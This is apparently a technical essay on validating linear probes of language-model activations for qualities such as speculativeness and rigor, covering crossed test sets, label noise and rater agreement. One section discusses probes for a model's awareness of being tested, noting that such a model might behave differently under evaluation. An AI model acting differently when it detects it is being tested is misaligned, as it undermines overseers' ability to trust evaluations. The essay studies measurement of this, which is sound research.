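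Suppose 90 of 100 speculative texts contain a hedge, and 10 of 100 settled texts do. The rule "a text with a hedge is speculative" classifies 90% of the texts in each class correctly, and it would do about as well on new texts from the same source. But on a crossed test set, which has equal numbers of hedged and unhedged texts in each class, the rule scores 50%. A probe that scores above 50% on the crossed set must be detecting something besides the hedge.

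A probe can also fail the crossed test when the activations contain exactly what it needs. Let the first number of each activation be 1 if the text's claims lack support and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 2 if the text has a hedge and 0 otherwise. The speculative mean is then (1, 1.8) and the settled mean is (0, 0.2), so the direction is (1, 1.6) and the threshold halfway between the means is 2.1. The four kinds of text score as follows:

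| | Hedged | Unhedged |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Settled | 3.2 | 0.0 |

Only the hedged texts score above 2.1, so the probe sorts texts exactly as the hedge rule does, although the first number alone would sort them perfectly. In the crossed set, a hedge adds 3.2 to the score and a lack of support adds 1. The AUROC is 1 among the hedged texts and also among the unhedged texts, which the 50% accuracy doesn't show. The best remedy is to balance the training texts so that half of each class contains a hedge. The class means are then (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the direction becomes (1, 0).

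A study of an image network suggests that probes rely heavily on features that often occur alongside the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses. They then collected pictures without horses that the horse probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to separate those from other pictures without horses. Probes trained this way, without any pictures of their object, still detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

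The two directions for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The procedure accounts for part of this similarity, because pictures that score high on the first probe will pull the second direction towards the first. The 74% accuracy is harder to explain this way. The same check would be easy to run on text by training a second probe on settled texts that the first one flagged, then measuring how well the second finds speculative texts.

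### One concept in 36 framings

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much a probe's direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. The probes were for a model's awareness of being tested, which matters because a model that recognises a test might behave differently. Researchers usually look for this awareness with a difference-of-means probe, built from one set of prompts stating that the model is being evaluated and another stating that it is dealing with real users.

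Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings. One evaluation framing describes a trial that human supervisors are watching live, and one deployment framing describes a private everyday chat. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 pairs, all placed around identical task text.

Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, including cases where the pairs shared one framing. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Two directions with no framing in common would therefore have a similarity of about 0.27.

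The framing could also reverse a study's conclusion. Two published studies had used such probes to test whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and they reached opposite answers. On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Noël found that the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing, with 21 positive correlations and 15 negative. The supervised trial gave +0.94 when contrasted with an agent halfway through a job, and −0.82 when contrasted with the private chat.

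Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends were not just noise in the test texts. When Noël split the 400 texts into random halves, the 36 slopes from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other.

The same problem could affect any direction that comes from telling a model how to behave, including the "speculative" direction in *The Assistant Axis*. "Write speculatively" and "propose bold hypotheses" both describe speculativeness but may well give different directions.

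### Why more framings help and more items do not

Let $d_{ij}$ be the difference between the two activations for task $i$ under pair of framings $j$. Roughly,

$$d_{ij} = c + f_j + e_i,$$

where $c$ is common to all framings, $f_j$ is specific to one pair and $e_i$ is specific to one task. Averaging over many tasks shrinks the contribution of $e_i$ towards zero, but if there is only one pair of framings, all of $f_j$ stays in the direction. In this experiment $e_i$ was tiny to begin with: a single task gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9925 to the one from the full set. The framing was what needed averaging. By the formula used earlier for sentiment, a common share of 27% means that one pair of framings gives a direction with a similarity of 0.52 to the common part, while ten unrelated pairs would give 0.89.

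A similar calculation applies to comparing models. Noël used a reliability coefficient that is 1 if a ranking of models would come out the same with any framings and any test texts:

$$R = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{F}{k} + \dfrac{T}{n} + \dfrac{E}{k\,n}}.$$

$M$ is the real variation between models, $k$ is the number of framings and $n$ is the number of samples of test texts. $F$ measures how far different framings favour different models, $T$ does the same for test texts, and $E$ is the remaining variation. $F$ was 13.4 times $T$, so adding test texts barely helps. With one framing, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test texts would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough for a reliable ranking if models really differ as much as the published scores imply.

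Adding training items helps when they differ in the irrelevant features that averaging needs to cancel. In another researcher's training set, whose questions vary in wording, the direction from a single item had a cosine similarity of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set, while directions from separate halves of the set had a similarity of 0.931 with each other. Scherbakov and colleagues also got much more stable directions from 128 stories than from eight. But ten thousand speculative texts that one model wrote from one instruction would vary mainly in topic. They would all share that model's style of speculation, and averaging would not remove it. Adding framings would not remove a cue that every framing shares either, so if they all produce hedges, the direction would still reflect hedging.

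### A direction with no relevant content

Noël also built directions that could contain nothing about testing. For each pair of training prompts, chance decided which one counted as the evaluation prompt:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random}.$$

The difference shared by all the pairs mostly cancels, and what remains is accidental. Across four models and two prompt formats, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the scores an earlier study had published for its real directions, and they scored higher than the real direction in two of the eight cases.

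The scoring rule was partly responsible. It took the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, in either direction, across 24 to 36 layers, so chance variation between layers could inflate the score.

The test set was also very easy to separate, because its "testing" half was synthetic multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" half was real user requests. A classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. When two groups of texts differ in that many ways, nearly any direction separates them a little, and arbitrary directions averaged 0.60 at a single layer. A set of speculative blog posts and encyclopedia entries on settled topics would have the same problem. A fair baseline for a probe is therefore the score of a content-free direction under the same rules, rather than 0.5.

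### Shuffled labels and matched rewrites

The content-free direction adapts the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. As Noël summarises them, the researcher trains the probe a second time on random labels and reports the gap between the two scores. A small gap means that the probe is flexible enough to fit anything. The control therefore rules out overfitting and, if both runs are scored the same way, inflated scores. It can't rule out a surface cue, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the cue and the quality.

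An experiment with generated texts shows the difference. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, developed a method for building training sets for almost any concept and tried it on ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. It has four steps:

1. Take one to three consecutive sentences from an old book as a template.
2. Have a language model write one text with the concept and one without it, both copying the template's sentence structure. In one pair, Jake says confidently, "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and Sarah posts that the followers need to see something.
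3. Have a separately prompted classifier relabel every text.
4. Keep only the pairs whose two texts receive opposite labels.

Between 8,296 and 15,350 texts remained for each concept. On Llama-3-8B, a last-token probe for ambition reached about 91% accuracy in the middle layers. When Abdelwahab and colleagues trained it on random labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. They took this as a sign that the probe relied on a meaningful rather than superficial link between activations and labels, but accuracy would also have fallen to about 50% if the probe had detected only the words "aim" and "reach".

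The researchers' results suggest that words explain most of the accuracy. A probe on the average activation at layer 0, where activations reflect only individual words, was 87% accurate. The matched rewrites made sentence structure a poor cue but did not control vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that subtle patterns may still reveal the label, and that they did not systematically check whether the texts followed their templates.

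Abdelwahab and colleagues also wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences each, with the concept present only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. The probe's average score at the latest word rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell afterwards, while a running average over the whole story lost the pattern. They see this as evidence that the model does more than pool words, but a probe for ambitious vocabulary in the current sentence would rise and fall in the same way. The stories show that an editor looking for speculative passages in a long document should score it sentence by sentence, since an average over the document would dilute them.

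If the concept is speculativeness, the generating model would probably fill the speculative texts with hedges unless its instructions prevented that. The method would need an extra rule, such as requiring both texts in a pair to contain the same number of hedges.

### Wording baselines and misleading test items

A more direct check for surface cues is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels, and see how much better the probe does. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used three such baselines. The first counted words and pairs of words, the second also counted short sequences of letters, and the third used an embedding model.

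The probes predicted whether a request to an AI system needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right, so guessing would score 12.5%. On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four models scored 92.5% to 94.8%. The baselines scored 83% to 86%, so most of the probes' accuracy was possible from wording alone.

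The researchers then wrote 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong label. One asks how many cables are on a list titled "Current Stock". The title suggests that answering requires checking live inventory, but the request gives the number. On these requests, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the baselines 36% to 39%.

The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from about 8 points to about 22 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Choo and colleagues take as evidence that the probes detect more than surface cues. That seems right, but the probes also lost more than 30 points, so wording strongly affects them. Garg's measure, the share of the available room above the baseline that a probe fills, fell from 0.57 to 0.36 for the Llama probe.

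Among the three labels, the probes were most robust on the one closest to the request's wording. On requests that were misleading about changes to the world, the Llama probe was right 97% of the time and the best baseline 79%. The researchers had defined that label by the verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" never counts as a change, even if the user means to book one. On requests that were misleading about the need for outside information, the probe was right 73% of the time and the best baseline 65%, a difference of six requests out of 77. Speculativeness is more like the need for outside information, because both depend on comparing what a text asks or claims with what it provides.

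A person or model reading the texts cannot replace a baseline trained on their wording. In experiments described in the forum post *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, Llama 3.2 3B wrote in prescribed modes, which in the first run were analytical, creative, uncertain, confident and emotional. A random forest (a combination of many decision trees, not a linear probe) then predicted the mode from the model's output probabilities, attention patterns and other internal measurements. It distinguished confident from uncertain writing 76.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, given only the finished texts, labelled 14 of 15 uncertain texts and 10 of 15 confident ones as analytical.

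The first run had no word-frequency baseline, so its 76.7% for confident and uncertain writing might come from wording rather than from a difference that existed only inside the model. A later run with other modes included this baseline, which reached 68%, within two percentage points of the internal measurements. The baseline identified Socratic writing 45% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude, so word counts contained information that Claude had missed as a reader.

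On topics absent from training, the internal measurements did better than the word-frequency version. After a further, nonlinear stage of training, they reached 78%, while the word-frequency version fell to 14%. This is some evidence that the measurements capture more than wording, though it comes from one small model and few texts. The same post describes a check on whether the classifier was detecting the instructions. The system prompt asked for Socratic reasoning, but the user's message overrode it and asked for plain exposition. The classifier could not distinguish the results from ordinary exposition, so it was not simply detecting the word "Socratic" in the prompt. Researchers who create speculative texts by prompting models could use the same test.

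### Properties a probe should ignore

The most thorough controls come from research on grammar. Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable and make little sense, so a probe for grammar could easily track one of those properties instead.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes a probe trained on ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe generally did better than the model's sentence probabilities on grammar benchmarks, but it did worse on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility. This is evidence that the probe detects grammar, because a probe that detected nonsense would have done well on those pairs.

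In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) ran four further tests of this kind on difference-of-means probes for 25 models. They counted a probe as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five percentage points.

The simplest test was to fit probes at the word just before the error in a sentence. In "These dogs likes to jump", that word is "dogs", where nothing is wrong yet. As expected, probes fitted there did no better than shuffled ones, while probes fitted at the error or at the end of the sentence often succeeded.

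In another test, the researchers reversed the usual link between grammaticality and probability by training probes on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would then learn the wrong sign. The equivalent in the hedge example would be a training set in which 10% of speculative texts and 90% of settled ones contain a hedge. The probe's direction would become (1, −1.6), and its accuracy on ordinary texts would fall from 90% to 10%. In the grammar test, the largest average drop in accuracy for any model was 3.2 percentage points.

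Li and Kim also applied the grammar probes to datasets about other properties, including plausibility, truth and how easily a sentence evokes an image. The probes succeeded on about 11% of these, compared with 56% of the grammar tests. Because of this overlap, Li and Kim averaged the directions for the other properties and removed that average from the probe's direction, the same way ablation removes a direction from an activation.

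The corrected probes did almost as well on grammar as the originals. When the researchers instead subtracted an average of directions from other grammar datasets, the probes fell to chance, which shows that the subtraction can remove a signal.

The same procedure would suit speculativeness, with the direction for hedges in well-supported texts removed. For rigor, the direction removed could be the one for technical vocabulary or for plausible conclusions. Subtracting one direction may leave other traces of a cue, so a crossed test set would still be necessary. A probe can also pass all of these tests and still be weak. In the five models with the strongest results, the grammar probes averaged only 67% accuracy in English.

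### Tracing the features behind a score

The controls so far require the builder to suspect a cue in advance. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer a way to find cues that nobody suspected. They approximated parts of Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, the kind of feature dictionary Mazzaccara and colleagues used, and traced which features contributed to a probe's score on each text.

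One of Palit and colleagues' probes separated positive from negative film reviews with 80% accuracy. The feature most informative about the probe's score was active in 87 of 100 reviews, and about equally active in positive and negative ones. The researchers conclude that it marks the language of film reviews rather than sentiment. A feature that is equally active in both classes can't help sort reviews, but it can shift the score, so a threshold chosen on film reviews might be wrong for restaurant reviews.

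Other probes showed similar traces of their training data. The reasoning probe came from comparing multi-step questions with one-step questions. A feature for either-or comparisons, such as "formal or casual", contributed to its score in 71 multi-step prompts and no one-step prompts. Many of the truth probe's training statements were about cities, and the probe drew on features for place names and the style of news reports.

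These descriptions are uncertain because researchers infer them from the texts that activate each feature. The supposed film-review feature also contributes to a probe for toxic language, and there the same study describes it as responding to swear words and slurs. The presence of individual features explained at most 23% of the variation in the sentiment scores, and only 8% at the probe's best layer. Tracing is therefore more useful for suggesting cues to test than for showing what a probe has learned.

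### A crossed design for speculativeness and rigor

A good test set for speculativeness would vary hedges and support independently. Hedges are easy to vary, but support takes more care. If the supported texts all report 12,000 patients and the unsupported ones all report 12, the size of the number becomes a new cue. A solution is to use each piece of evidence and each conclusion equally often in both classes, so that only the combination determines the label:

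| Evidence | "The drug lowers blood pressure in rodents" | "The drug lowers blood pressure in people" |
|---|---|---|
| A large trial found an effect in mice | Supported | Unsupported |
| A large trial found an effect in adult volunteers | Unsupported | Supported |

Each combination appears once with "lowers" and once with "may lower", which gives eight texts for this topic.

A scoring rule that adds up a weight for each word cannot separate the supported texts from the unsupported ones. A text's score is the evidence's total plus the conclusion's total, so the two supported texts have the same combined score as the two unsupported ones. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, because one class contains both the highest and the lowest of the four scores unless there are ties. The design works only if the evidence and the conclusion use different words for the same group, such as "mice" and "rodents".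 Otherwise, a text that mentions both mice and people is always unsupported, and a word list can detect that.

A probe could still score well by detecting whether the evidence and the conclusion are about the same subject. Examples on other topics should therefore have other kinds of gap between evidence and conclusion, such as a causal conclusion drawn from a correlation, or a conclusion about decades drawn from a month-long trial.

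With ten topics and four writers, the design gives 320 texts, 160 in each class. The writers should include people and more than one language model, and each model should work from several differently worded instructions, for the reason Noël found. The builder would train on some topics and writers and test on the rest, since probes that do well on familiar sources often fail on new ones.

The results would help show whether a successful probe had learned to detect support, hedging, or only features of its training examples. A probe for support should have an AUROC well above 0.5 among both hedged and unhedged texts, including those on new topics by new writers. A hedge detector would have an AUROC near 0.5 within each group, and adding a hedge to a text would change its output far more than removing the support would. A probe that had learned only its training examples would do well only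 on familiar topics and writers. For comparison, the builder should also report results for a wording baseline and for directions computed from randomly flipped labels.

Rigor needs a similar design, with technical wording in place of hedges and soundness depending on the combination of question and method. An anonymous questionnaire is a good way to learn what nurses believe about handwashing but a poor way to learn how often they wash their hands, and the opposite is true of discreet observation on the ward. Each study can be written in technical prose ("a self-administered questionnaire, n = 400") and in plain prose ("we gave 400 nurses a form to fill in"). Each can also have an expected or a surprising result, because the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied confused valid arguments with plausible conclusions. Crossing question, method, wording and result gives sixteen texts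 for each pair of questions.

Balancing hedged and unhedged examples doesn't settle how to label the hedged ones for speculativeness. "The drug may lower blood pressure in people" claims less than "The drug lowers blood pressure in people", so the trial in mice partly supports it. If speculativeness is how far a claim goes beyond its support, adding "may" to an unsupported claim should lower its score, whereas a hedge detector would raise it. A builder can label the underlying claim and ignore the hedge, or ask readers how far each full sentence goes beyond its evidence, and the two choices would train different probes.

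## Whose judgement the labels record

A supervised probe learns to predict its labels, so a probe for rigor predicts what its raters call rigorous. If the raters score texts higher for having long methods sections, a probe that matches them perfectly will do the same. Testing on new topics and writers can't reveal this bias if the same raters label the test texts.

### Experts, crowds and judge models

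Experts are the obvious choice for labelling rigor because they can recognise an unsuitable method, but they are expensive and their judgements reflect more than the text. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) cites evidence that reviewers who can see authors' names are biased by institutional prestige and gender, and that novice reviewers penalise papers submitted for a second time. Removing the names from the texts doesn't remove the bias from the labels, and a probe could still learn it from the content, for example if prestigious groups run larger experiments. According to the same paper, reviewers in different research areas also use scores differently, so a probe trained on several areas at once could partly learn to recognise the area.

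A crowd of non-specialists can label far more texts, but the experiments by Eriksson and by Väth and colleagues suggest that irrelevant equations and neuroscience would raise the crowd's ratings. A rubric makes a crowd more consistent by replacing the overall judgement with specific items, but it also narrows the quality being labelled. If the rubric gives a point for reporting a sample size, the probe can predict that point by detecting strings such as "n = 400".

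Language models are the cheapest judges and can be very consistent. *APRES* (2026) replaced the two committees of a peer-review experiment with language models and found that they often disagreed less than human committees do. Agreement varied more between models from different families, and in some cases it was worse than a random baseline. But consistency is only weak evidence that a judge is good, since a judge that only counted hedges would also be perfectly consistent.

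### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Even a perfect probe will not match imperfect labels. Suppose a shared standard divides texts equally into speculative and settled, and each label departs from that standard with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two raters agree on a text if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

Now take a probe that matches the standard exactly, and pick one text labelled speculative and one labelled settled. If both labels are right, the probe ranks the pair correctly. If both are wrong, it ranks them the wrong way round. If only one is wrong, the two texts really belong to the same class, and the probe has an even chance of agreeing with the labels. Its expected AUROC is therefore

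$$(1-e)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2e(1-e) = 1-e.$$

With $e = 0.1$, two raters agree 82% of the time and the ceiling is 0.90. A probe that scores 0.88 on such labels has almost no room to improve.

The ceiling on a probe's agreement with a rater is higher than the raters' agreement with each other, because both raters make mistakes and a perfect probe makes none. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) correctly argues that low agreement between reviewers limits how well any outside system can match them, but a probe can exceed the reviewers' own level of agreement without anything being wrong.

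Having more raters label each text raises the ceiling. The majority of three raters is wrong with probability $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$, or 0.028 when $e$ is 0.1, so the ceiling rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

Random mistakes do much less harm in the training set. With balanced classes, the difference-of-means direction becomes

$$\big[(1-e)\mu_{+} + e\,\mu_{-}\big] - \big[e\,\mu_{+} + (1-e)\mu_{-}\big] = (1-2e)(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}).$$

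Random labelling mistakes shorten a probe's direction but don't otherwise change it, and its length doesn't affect how the probe ranks texts. The builder just needs more texts to estimate the direction. It may therefore make sense to label many training texts once each and save repeated labels for the test set. Mistakes that follow a pattern do change the direction. If raters tend to label hedged texts as speculative regardless of the evidence, the direction will partly reflect hedging, and more texts labelled the same way won't correct it.

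### How much peer reviewers agree

Peer review is the largest source of expert ratings that bear on rigor, and machine-learning conferences have measured its consistency. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, sent 166 papers to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the result that drew most attention was that the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports an estimate from the experiment that subjective differences accounted for 50% of the variation in scores.

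NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, after the conference had grown considerably. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers. Because most papers are rejected, even committees deciding at random would often agree. At the same acceptance rates, random decisions would have produced disagreement on 37.5% of papers in 2014 and about 35% in 2021. Actual disagreement was therefore only 31% lower than chance in 2014 and 35% lower in 2021. These percentages are also the kappa values, because QWK reduces to this calculation when there are only two possible verdicts.

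Acceptance is a poor label for rigor anyway, since a sound paper can be rejected for being uninteresting. Reviewers for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, score soundness, presentation and contribution separately from 1 to 4, and also give an overall rating. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analysed 75,859 of these reviews and estimated that about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their overall rating by one level. The soundness scores are a better starting point for rigor labels than the acceptance decisions.

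Individual reviewers can give the same ICLR paper very different overall ratings. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of reviewers of the same paper and found that 34% of pairs gave identical ratings and nearly 20% differed by at least four points. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) gives correlations between pairs of reviewers, including some from CCN, a conference where submitters reviewed one another's abstracts.

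For graded scores, the ceiling has a similar form. If each score is a shared standard plus an independent error, and two reviewers' scores have a correlation of $r$, then the standard itself has a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with one reviewer's scores. Its correlation with the average of $k$ reviewers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}.$$

| Reviews | Correlation between two reviewers | Ceiling against one reviewer | Ceiling against the average of four |
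|---|---|---|---|
| CCN 2023 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| ICLR 2023, confidence 2 of 5 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ICLR 2023, confidence 5 of 5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

*The ceilings are calculated from the reported correlations.*

Keeping only the most confident reviews would help a lot, but only 10% of the ICLR reviewers reported the highest confidence.

Reviewers can also come to agree simply by moving their scores towards one another's. *The Review Lottery* cites a study of a language-processing conference in which reviewers' final scores depended largely on their initial scores and how far those were from the other reviewers' scores. This kind of agreement doesn't make the labels any better, and it breaks the formulas' assumption that reviewers' errors are independent.

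### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, took more care over this. They asked whether language models could judge AI safety research proposals, a task with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

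Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so deferring to a discussion partner couldn't directly raise it. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Among strongly confident judgements made after discussion, agreement was 68%. By the formula above, a judge's accuracy could be at most about 62% in the first case and 80% in the second.

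After discussion, agreement rose only among the strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the total. Across all levels of confidence, it fell slightly, to 49%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often one proposal could appear, which left a benchmark of 92 pairs.

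Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate uses a score for each proposal sampled from researchers outside the original discussion pair, so the two scores could come from different people. Using only pairs of proposals that the same outside researcher had scored gives 83%, but there are just 50 such pairs. In both cases, filtering had already removed the close calls. Filtering labels for speculativeness in this way would give a cleaner test, but it would leave out the borderline passages that an editor most needs help with.

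The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between all of them and the researchers is fairly clear.

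Part of the gap arises because the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told judges not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A probe trained on such verdicts to detect research quality could instead learn to detect how well a proposal answers its question.

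The human labels are also limited by the time researchers had to make them. They had 90 minutes to score the 15 proposals for five questions and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. A person with a day to check the literature might well have chosen differently.

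### When raters hold different standards

Baig and colleagues' transcripts suggest that many disagreements are not mistakes, although the ceiling formulas treat them all as mistakes. When they classified the causes of disagreement, 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal and 6% from confusing text, and these do look like mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Another 9% arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. This would matter even more for speculativeness, since a claim can seem unsupported to someone who hasn't read the supporting study.

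An agreement rate doesn't show whether raters disagree because they have different standards or because they make random mistakes. Suppose two raters label 100 texts, each calling 50 of them speculative. Rater A counts any bold conjecture as speculative, even one that its author labels as a conjecture, while rater B counts only claims stated as fact without evidence. Both apply their standards perfectly but differ on 18 texts, so their agreement is 82%, as in the example with $e = 0.1$. But the ceiling of 0.90 no longer applies. A probe that learned A's standard would have an AUROC of 1 on A's labels and 0.82 on B's.

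Adding raters doesn't solve this problem, because the majority label gets closer to whichever standard more of the raters hold. Recruiting a few more people like A could therefore change what the probe learns. More raters would bring the label closer to a shared standard if they had one and disagreed only because of random mistakes.

One way to check whether raters disagree at random or because they hold different standards is to have them label some texts again a few weeks later. Raters who hold different standards will agree with their own earlier labels much more often than with one another's, whereas the two rates will be about the same if the disagreements are random.

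Another way to check whether raters A and B share a standard is to train a probe on each rater's labels, then test both probes on both raters' labels for new texts. If the raters share a standard, the two probes should do about equally well on A's labels, and likewise on B's. If they don't, each probe should do best on its own rater's labels. The test would also show whether the model's activations contain the information for both standards or only one.

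A third option is to predict the whole distribution of ratings. Suppose every reviewer gives one paper a 3 for rigor, while half give another paper a 1 and half a 5. A ridge probe trained on averages learns to give both papers a 3. A probe with a separate list of weights $w_g$ for each grade $g$ can distinguish them:

$$p(g \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_g \cdot h(x))}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k \cdot h(x))}.$$

An editor could then see that the second paper is contested, which is more useful than learning that it is average. Fitting such a probe requires several ratings for at least some of the texts. The ICLR data used in *Learning What Evaluators Value* has about four ratings per paper, though few of the reviewers will have rated enough papers to fit a probe to their ratings alone.

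### When one model labels and another is probed

A judge model can produce thousands of labels in an afternoon, but using one risks circularity because it may share the probed model's biases. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one on another's output. Ji and colleagues' study of uncertainty had a version of this problem, since the same judge selected the training questions and scored the steered answers.

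Suppose a judge labels 90% of texts correctly but always labels confident, unsupported advertisements as settled. One probe has learned speculativeness perfectly, and another has learned to reproduce the judge's labels. Against those labels, the first probe is 90% accurate and the second 100%, so a builder who picks the higher-scoring probe will pick the one that repeats the judge's mistakes. The second probe would also transfer well to new topics, as long as the same judge labelled them.

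To find out whether a probe has learned the judge's mistakes, the builder needs labels from a method that doesn't share them. People can label a random sample of the texts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they disagree with the judge on 30 of 300 texts. If the probe matches the judge on most of those 30, it has learned the judge's mistakes, but if it mostly matches the people, it has learned something more accurate than its labels. Constructed texts, such as those about trials in mice and people, can provide the same check without raters, because the builder knows which conclusions the evidence supports. A second judge from another company is a weaker check, since both judges may make the same mistakes.

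High agreement between a judge model and people is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model's labels are correct. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts assessed 226 criticisms from reviews of seven ICLR papers, including whether each criticism was sound. The experts agreed with the judge model slightly more (0.624) than with one another (0.597). By that measure, the model could replace one of the experts. But if both the experts and the model give too much credit to fluently written criticisms, that shared bias raises their agreement.

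### Measuring style with the content held fixed

*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) presents a method that comes close to measuring the gap between a text's claims and its evidence. The aim was to separate hype from strong results in machine-learning papers, since both can lead to bold language.

For each of 8,485 ICLR submissions, a language model extracted the methods, experiments and results, leaving out the authors' narrative. A model then wrote 30 new abstracts from that material in the style of 30 personas, from cautious to visionary, including a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student". GPT-4o compared the original abstract with each new one and decided which made the stronger claims. The researchers turned these verdicts into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which abstract 1 beats abstract 2 with probability

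$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1 + \pi_2}, \qquad s = \log \pi.$$

An abstract whose score $s$ is one point higher than another's should win 73% of the time. The scores of the submissions ranged from −4.74 to 4.53.

The comparison corrects for the strength of the results. If a paper reports a large improvement, the personas can claim one too, so the original scores high only if it makes stronger claims than they do. Hedging lowers the score, as the definition of speculativeness requires, because the researchers count stressing limitations and uncertainty as weaker rhetoric.

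The scores barely depended on which personas the researchers used. Two separate sets of 15 personas ranked the abstracts similarly, with an average correlation of 0.89. To check GPT-4o's judgements, Qiu and colleagues recruited 42 people with computer-science degrees to compare 69 pairs of abstracts, with about six people per pair. The majority judgement matched GPT-4o's on 88.4% of pairs.

The score had almost no correlation with the average reviewer rating (−0.015), although it predicted citations after the researchers controlled for those ratings. Qiu and colleagues explain that reviewers assess the whole paper, not just the abstract. Overall reviewer ratings are therefore unlikely to work as labels for overclaiming.

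The persona abstracts could also serve as contrastive examples, since the versions of each paper have the same results and are similar in length. But a difference-of-means probe trained on them could learn only the voices of the visionary personas. The builder should test the probe on personas left out of training, and give the model the results as well as the abstract, because the abstract alone may not show how far a claim exceeds the evidence.

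Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the biases of its judge. Their human check covers only part of the process, because participants decided which abstract made stronger claims, not whether those claims went beyond the results. The method's assessment of whether they did depends on the extraction step and on the range of abstracts the personas wrote. To check this part, experts could read the results sections of a few hundred papers and mark the claims that go beyond them.

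In recent papers, the labels would also correlate with the use of language models. Among submissions from 2024 and 2025, estimated use was 20.9% in the tenth of abstracts with the strongest rhetoric and 9.0% in the tenth with the weakest. A probe trained on these scores could learn to detect machine-assisted prose rather than overclaims. Submissions from 2017 to 2023 would make a safer training set, because estimated use was near zero at every level of rhetoric.
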